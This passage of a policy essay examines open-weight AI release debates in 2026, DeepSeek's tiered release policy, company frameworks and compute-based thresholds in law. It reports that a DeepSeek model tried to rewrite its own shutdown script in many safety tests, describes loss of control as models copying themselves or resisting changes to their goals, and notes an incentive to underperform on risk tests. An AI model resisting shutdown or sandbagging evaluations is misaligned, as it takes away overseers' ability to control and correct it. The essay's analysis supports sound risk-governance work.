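The writer objected that this would require worldwide surveillance within about two years, and that a lead of six to twelve months was too short to build it. The writer saw no defense against the worst uses of open models, but still did not support regulating them at the time, and hoped that people would find an alternative before the danger became extreme.

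### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The model alarmed American companies because it came close to their best models at a fraction of the cost, although government testers found it well behind those models at hacking.

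Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* describes how the US administration went from putting innovation first to requiring advance notice of new models, and in June it had blocked two of Anthropic's. Some officials were now considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models and sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

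On July 24 technology companies responded with an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, championed it. Google and OpenAI did not sign until the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that 235 companies eventually signed. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not.

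Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argued that open weights let startups, hospitals and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices. Customers could also keep control of their data and switch suppliers more easily. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control, but rejected a ban for reasons directly related to the offense-defense balance.

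Some supporters of openness argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, rehearse for them and respond. They said open models let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards, as happens with open-source software, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. They wanted protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", which in practice would leave the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a release.

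The argument about defenders is strongest when attackers already have a model of similar strength. If they do not, publishing one equips both sides at the same time. Seger and colleagues had disputed the comparison with open-source software in 2023, because people can usually repair a program's flaws more easily than a model's. The letter does not address that objection or mention biology.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27 as planned. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) described a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a download size of 1.56 terabytes. Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the letter the same day.

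Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He thought publishing weights was irrelevant to that danger, since the worst model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army.

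His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that AI systems would be badly aligned. He thought open weights might be riskier here than closed models, because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to rules about biological weapons out of self-interest.

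Amodei agreed with much of what the letter said about competition and customer control. He rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. Defense would take years even in the best case, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

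The two sides were partly talking about different things, so both could be right. The signatories argued from cybersecurity and Amodei from biology, the two fields that Shevlane and Dafoe had contrasted in 2020. Amodei also overstated the letter's certainty, because the signatories had written only that openness "may be" an important path to safety.

Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions. But a test can show how much a model helps an attacker without showing how quickly a health service could respond, which is the other half of the asymmetry he described. He also did not explain in his statement what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. Alexander called the statement ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so a policy of welcoming only harmless models might soon exclude the best ones.

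Latent Space found that some readers thought the statement was a reasonable clarification, others suspected Anthropic of still trying to slow the spread of advanced AI, and some were openly hostile. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance* judged Amodei at least consistent, since he had also warned about his own company's models. His Senate testimony supports that judgment. In both 2023 and 2026, he feared future open models, warned about biological attacks and argued that somebody had to measure the danger.

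On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had defended open weights days earlier. The two positions are compatible, because someone can support publishing today's models and still want the power to slow down the next ones.

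### What might have moved the critics

The table lists the main statements in order.

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever | Share for now, and become less open as AI gets closer |
| March 2023 | Sutskever | Open-sourcing extremely powerful AI is a bad idea |
| April 2023 | Sutskever | Good for weaker models, irresponsible above some level |
| July 2023 | Amodei | The growth of open models is on a dangerous path |
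| July 2023 | Bengio | Evaluate future models carefully before release |
| Late 2023 | Seger and colleagues | Some future models will be too risky to publish, at least at first |
| February 2024 | Hinton | Regulators should close off large models |
| July 2024 | Bengio | Probably beneficial for now, and governments should draw the line |
| November 2025 | MIRI | Halt progress toward superintelligence, open or closed |
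| July 2026 | Amodei | No ban, but compulsory tests for all capable models |
| August 2026 | Alexander | Neutral |

Critics of openness mostly kept their positions between 2015 and 2026, but Alexander dropped his objection, OpenAI went from defending secrecy to defending open weights, and by 2026 even the critics who most feared open models seldom asked for a ban on those models alone.

The weakness of early models is an obvious explanation for why some critics tolerated open weights. Bengio tolerated them in 2024 because existing systems were "apparently not yet powerful enough" to be catastrophic, and Seger and colleagues had thought much the same. The first controlled trials of biological uplift cannot have produced the views in Seger's paper or Sutskever's Stanford talk, because both came before the trials. Bengio wrote after the trials, but the only experiment he mentioned when discussing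 open source had made him more worried. It found that GPT-4 was better than ordinary people at persuading someone whose Facebook page it had seen. The trials probably helped critics who already favored a threshold to defend tolerating existing models, but they do not explain why Alexander was neutral in 2026, when models were much stronger.

The discovery that people could easily remove safeguards was central to Hinton's argument for keeping models closed. For critics overall, it had more influence on the kind of limit they wanted than on how strict they were. Seger and colleagues advised developers to consider both what a model could do at release and how someone might fine-tune it to make it dangerous. That advice leads to a threshold based on a model's abilities rather than its refusals.

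Alexander changed his mind partly because he had not realized in 2015 that people who download a model would lack the computing power to improve it. His account is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because a critic named his own mistake. But this explanation does not apply to everyone, since Sutskever had already specified an attacker with an overwhelming amount of hardware in his 2016 email, and Bostrom and Hibbard had also considered the cost of computing.

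The high cost of training can also be an argument against open weights. Hinton objected to them because they give criminals models they could never afford to train. That cost may not remain a barrier, however. One of the MIRI team's posts suggests that the computing needed to match an earlier model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. If costs fell in proportion, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost less than $2 million a year later.

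Alexander also relied on the lead that expensive training gives closed developers. He estimated this lead at about six months and thought it would give people time to prepare if closed models were safe, but he admitted that nobody yet knows how to make them safe.

Chinese releases explain why critics gave up on national bans better than they explain why critics proposed thresholds based on ability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that if the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and release them, and they would reach American users with less oversight. Kimi K3 made that argument hard to dismiss. But critics were already proposing ability thresholds in 2023, when Russell told the Senate that China was mostly building inferior copies of American systems. A Chinese developer can also ignore an American testing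 rule as easily as an American ban. Amodei's answer was to seek China's agreement on testing, and MIRI's was to seek its agreement to stop.

Political cost certainly influenced Alexander, who predicted that fighting the supporters of open weights would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". If other critics stayed silent for the same reason, some may still think publication is a mistake. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single serious misuse could turn the public against openness altogether, and recommends clear thresholds for release partly to prevent this, whereas Alexander preferred to let the first incident persuade people. Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by political caution, since the company refused to sign a popular letter and lost allies as a result.

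Commercial interest affects nearly everyone in the dispute. Sutskever admitted that OpenAI was keeping its models closed in 2023 because of competition, not danger. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Cheap open models threaten that value. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* observes that many of the people leading the discussion have an incentive to make open models look weak.

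Supporters of openness have interests too. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, pointed out that Nvidia benefits when many customers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. He said academics like himself also benefit, because they depend on open models for their research.

The companies' commercial interests alone don't predict their positions well. OpenAI and Google also earn money from closed models, yet they signed the letter. Days earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected his company from Chinese competitors, and the tests he proposed would also apply to Anthropic. The tests might still favor closed developers, who could cite filters and monitoring as evidence of safety, while open-weight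 developers would have to show that their models were safe without them.

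## Capability thresholds in release policies and law

Companies that favor openness have also begun to limit what they will publish. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek posted a 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. In it, the company commits to generally publishing weights and explains when it will withhold them.

It is unclear how firm the policy is. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, but gave no reason. Copies remained on social media, and several outlets had already described the contents in detail.

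### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek approves the release of a model's weights separately from its hosted service, so it may offer a model on its website but withhold the weights. It assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very influential ones. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model, for example because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

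In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is less worrying than one that deceives them unprompted (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). That distinction is less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can change its tendencies by fine-tuning it.

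Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters of its hosted service, since people who download the weights do not get those filters. DeepSeek commissioned the safety organization Concordia AI to examine a version of V4 Pro. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of Concordia's tests with the filters on, and in 40 percent with them off. The higher figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to publish weights.

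DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that people can use through a developer's service. It assigns a tier in each area:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after an ordinary assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyze how close it comes to certain "red lines", apply safeguards, finish the tests without filters, consider releasing it in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
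- **L3:** The model matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company records it internally. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee must approve these releases too.

The five red lines across the four areas come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each takes account of who might cause the harm, where the model would run and what it would enable. The analysis therefore concerns how harm could occur, while the tiers depend only on comparisons between models.

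When DeepSeek estimates a risk, it records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk, according to the fullest account of the policy, 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Recording the cumulative contribution responds to the worry that small increases add up. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead, and can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

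### A hypothetical model

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. The real policy relies on expert judgment and sets no numerical limits, so these scores are a simplification.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 54 | 76 | 62 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 60 | 41 | L1 |
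| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 57 | 44 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 42 | 30 | L1 |

The new model averages about 44, compared with 47 for the open-weight models. An overall ranking would therefore have put it in L1 despite its jump in hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek does not use overall rankings for this purpose.

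Because of the hacking score, DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis. Suppose it finds that a moderately skilled group could use the model to break into small, poorly defended networks, but not into a power company. DeepSeek must then apply safeguards, prioritizing those that still work after release. Filtering the training data might qualify, but a filter on the website would not. The committee might approve the hosted service first, give security companies two months with the model, and then allow the download.

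If a competitor publishes a model that scores 65 in hacking while the committee is deliberating, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and the company no longer needs the committee's approval, although its model is exactly as capable as before. L1 is a marginal-risk rule. It permits a release because people can already download something stronger. Its advantage over a rule that allows small increases is that an L1 model can never raise the maximum ability available to attackers. But if the strongest open-weight model is already too dangerous, the rule still allows companies to release others that are nearly as dangerous.

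L3 is closer to a capability threshold. The company still assigns the tier by comparison, but it must then show that the model stays below a fixed red line. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish the model, the opposite of what the early marginal-risk test implied.

The strictest tier may seldom apply. DeepSeek trailed the closed frontier by months in CAISI's tests, and a company that far behind will mostly produce L1 and L2 models. Even an L3 model can become L2 once closed developers release a better one. Much will depend on how strictly DeepSeek applies the red lines to L2.

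### Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines

Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, adopted release thresholds in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Framework* covers hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Meta starts from a catastrophe, such as an unskilled person making a known biological weapon, and identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute to it.

If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the framework calls for Meta to stop developing it. If the model would help significantly but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk. Meta may release a model that gives no significant help.

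These levels describe harm more directly than DeepSeek's comparisons do, but they are hard to measure. Meta acknowledged that evaluation science could not yet provide definitive numbers. The word "uniquely" also raises the baseline problem again, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could already carry out with another model.

Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it launched in April 2026. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself, so the closed launch does not show that the framework stopped a release. But it does show that a company's written commitment to a threshold is a poor guide to whether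 it will keep publishing models that fall below it.

OpenAI applied its general safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, to its open release of gpt-oss. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Few of those safeguards still work once the weights are released, so the policy comes close to prohibiting the open release of any model that reaches High. OpenAI's finding that even its altered version of gpt-oss stayed below High was therefore very important.

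Thinking Machines puts more weight on conditions outside the model. It considers both whether the model is safe and whether defenders are ready for it, meaning that organizations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress. If defenders are not ready, the company can start with a monitored service, let customers fine-tune the model on the company's own computers, or give vetted defenders access. It would widen access only as the evidence allows.

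Under this approach, a model too dangerous to publish in March could be acceptable in September. Like any delay, the approach is better suited to hacking risks than to biological ones. Thinking Machines concedes that every stage also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. It wants the stages to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model once attackers have better ones. The company has not named an ability that would stop a release, so its approach relies more on judgment than Meta's or DeepSeek's.

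### NTIA's advice to wait

Governments have been slower than companies to set capability thresholds. In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out needing them later.

NTIA recommended that the government continually collect evidence, by supporting research and tests, and judge it against indicators chosen in advance. If the risks became serious enough, the government would act, for instance by limiting access to a class of models. NTIA also wanted officials to develop the needed expertise beforehand.

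This was a reasonable response to the evidence of 2024, but it depended on the government acting quickly. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, an agency that starts studying a danger when it appears in a closed model has about that long to assess it and agree on a response. After that, it can only prevent further releases. Monitoring therefore works much better if the government has already decided what finding would make it act.

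### Why lawmakers counted computing

When lawmakers did set thresholds, they usually counted the computing used in training. A developer knows this figure before it trains a model, whereas nobody can test a dangerous ability until the model exists. It is also cheap to calculate and hard to argue about. For an ordinary language model, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data.

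The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Publishers of open-weight models can avoid some of the act's paperwork, but above the threshold they lose that exemption, though the act does not forbid them to publish. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can decide that a model trained with less computing does.

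California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against mass casualties and other critical harms, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. An early draft alarmed publishers of open weights because it required developers to be able to shut a model down. The legislature later limited that duty to copies under the developer's control.

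Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The European presumption therefore covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, although V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

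Training compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. A compute threshold would treat the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* alike, even though the filtered models had learned less about dangerous biology.

Fine-tuning is another gap in the rules. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Undoing safety training takes far less, so people who make an open-weight model more dangerous will hardly ever reach that limit.

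Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such rules to work. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use computing only to decide which models to examine more closely, and rely on other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. This narrower use is better because it spares most small developers from scrutiny, and a developer included by mistake faces some testing instead of a ban. But regulators would have to lower the limit as training became more efficient, or add models individually, as the European Commission can.

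### Washington and Beijing

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for NTIA's report. His administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, encouraged open weights and left developers to decide whether to release their models. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, but the state can fine it for violating its policy.

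By mid-2026 the federal government had become more interventionist, and some officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The ban would have restricted models by country of origin, regardless of how dangerous they were, so it was not a capability threshold. Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests of all capable models comes closer to one.

China has encouraged open weights, but there are signs that it wants more control over the strongest models. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (January 2025) observed that concern about risk was growing in China as models became more capable. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published version 2.0 of its non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which recommends grading risks partly by how capable a system is and how widely people use it.

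In July 2026, *Китай хоче обмежити доступ до своїх ШІ-моделей із-за кордону*, an article from Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service (Радіо Свобода), reported that China wanted to limit foreign access to its AI models. Such a limit would apply whether or not a model was dangerous, and it might serve commercial or strategic aims more than safety. Still, a government that wants to keep its best models at home has a reason to support companies that publish only weaker ones.

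Alibaba and Tencent are moving in the same direction as DeepSeek. Guancha (观察者网) reported that both had recently announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. If the steps work, the companies could keep publishing strong general models while giving up mainly the abilities that worry critics. It may be hard to reduce these abilities without making the models worse at programming.

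### Who sets the line

Companies still decide most of these questions themselves. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy separates the people who test models from those who manage releases, which should help. But some committee members come from teams whose work depends on releasing models, and 刘 doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

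Outside evaluators can provide some independence, but the organization that tested DeepSeek's model also helped write the red lines, and DeepSeek commissioned the test. DeepSeek promises to summarize its evaluations and explain each release in a document that accompanies the model, but it does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for L3, the tier where outsiders would most want to check its reasoning.

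A Chinese company may also find it difficult to publish more. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao, 2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for serious risks. Chang and Hsiao wrote that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information confidential.

Bengio argues that elected governments should set the threshold, since the public would bear the harm. Companies can reply that they understand their own models better and can revise a policy in weeks, while a legislature may take years. The two approaches can be combined if the government defines the unacceptable harm and developers propose how to measure it. California's SB 53 partly combines them, since companies write their own policies but risk a penalty for breaking them.

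### Dangers that tests miss

A threshold is useful only if testers discover the danger before the weights are public. If they examine ten models that are too dangerous to release, and have an independent 90 percent chance of recognizing each one, the chance that they wrongly clear at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. DeepSeek plans to monitor for problems after a release and adjust its training in response, but that can improve only the next version.

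Comparing models adds another source of error. If two equally capable models each attempt 100 tasks and succeed about half the time, chance alone will typically separate their scores by five or six points. In the hypothetical case, a model that scored 50 in hacking would fall in L1 and one that scored 56 in L2, though they might be equally capable. The developer also has an incentive to try less hard on these tests than on the benchmarks it advertises, because a low score here brings fewer obligations.

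Thresholds can be useful even with imperfect tests if developers leave a safety margin for capabilities that testers missed or that users may add later through fine-tuning. For example, if OpenAI's experts can raise a model's score by ten points before release, a developer might assume that others will eventually raise it by twenty and require the model to score at least twenty points below the limit. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, and a large one would keep many harmless models from the public. But the alternative is to decide without tests, which would lead to more mistakes, both in releasing dangerous models and in withholding harmless ones.

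### When one developer ignores the rule

One careless developer can undo the caution of the others, because anyone can download its model. Rules that depend on what competitors release make this worse. Under DeepSeek's policy, a rival's release can move a model from L2 to L1. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

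Capability thresholds can help against hacking, because few companies can train models near the frontier, and a delay by several of them would give defenders useful time. Critics who conclude that thresholds drive customers away from careful companies and do little for the public are therefore too pessimistic about hacking. They are closer to right about biology, where one published model might be enough to enable an attack.

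A fixed limit would at least stop companies from using each other's carelessness as an excuse. DeepSeek could set one by also applying its red lines in full to L1 models. It would then sometimes withhold a model weaker than one people could already download, which would achieve little by itself and be hard to justify to customers. Such a rule therefore probably needs an agreement between governments, including those of China and the United States.

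### The cost to small developers

Large companies can afford testers, lawyers and an ethics committee more easily than a university or a ten-person startup can. During the debate over SB 1047, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. If a threshold makes publishing too expensive for small groups, it may concentrate AI in the companies that supporters of openness most want to challenge.

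As written, most thresholds exempt small developers. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a typical university model would fall in DeepSeek's L1. Small, specialized models are harder to set thresholds for. A model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses, for example, may be cheap to make and more useful to an attacker than a large chatbot. The revoked US order therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

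The burden also depends on the kind of evidence the rule requires. A small developer could afford to run a test like AISI's simulated attack many times if the government provided the network and staff, but most startups could not afford an eight-week laboratory trial. Public agencies could run the expensive trials on a few leading models and require smaller developers only to show that their own models are weaker than these.
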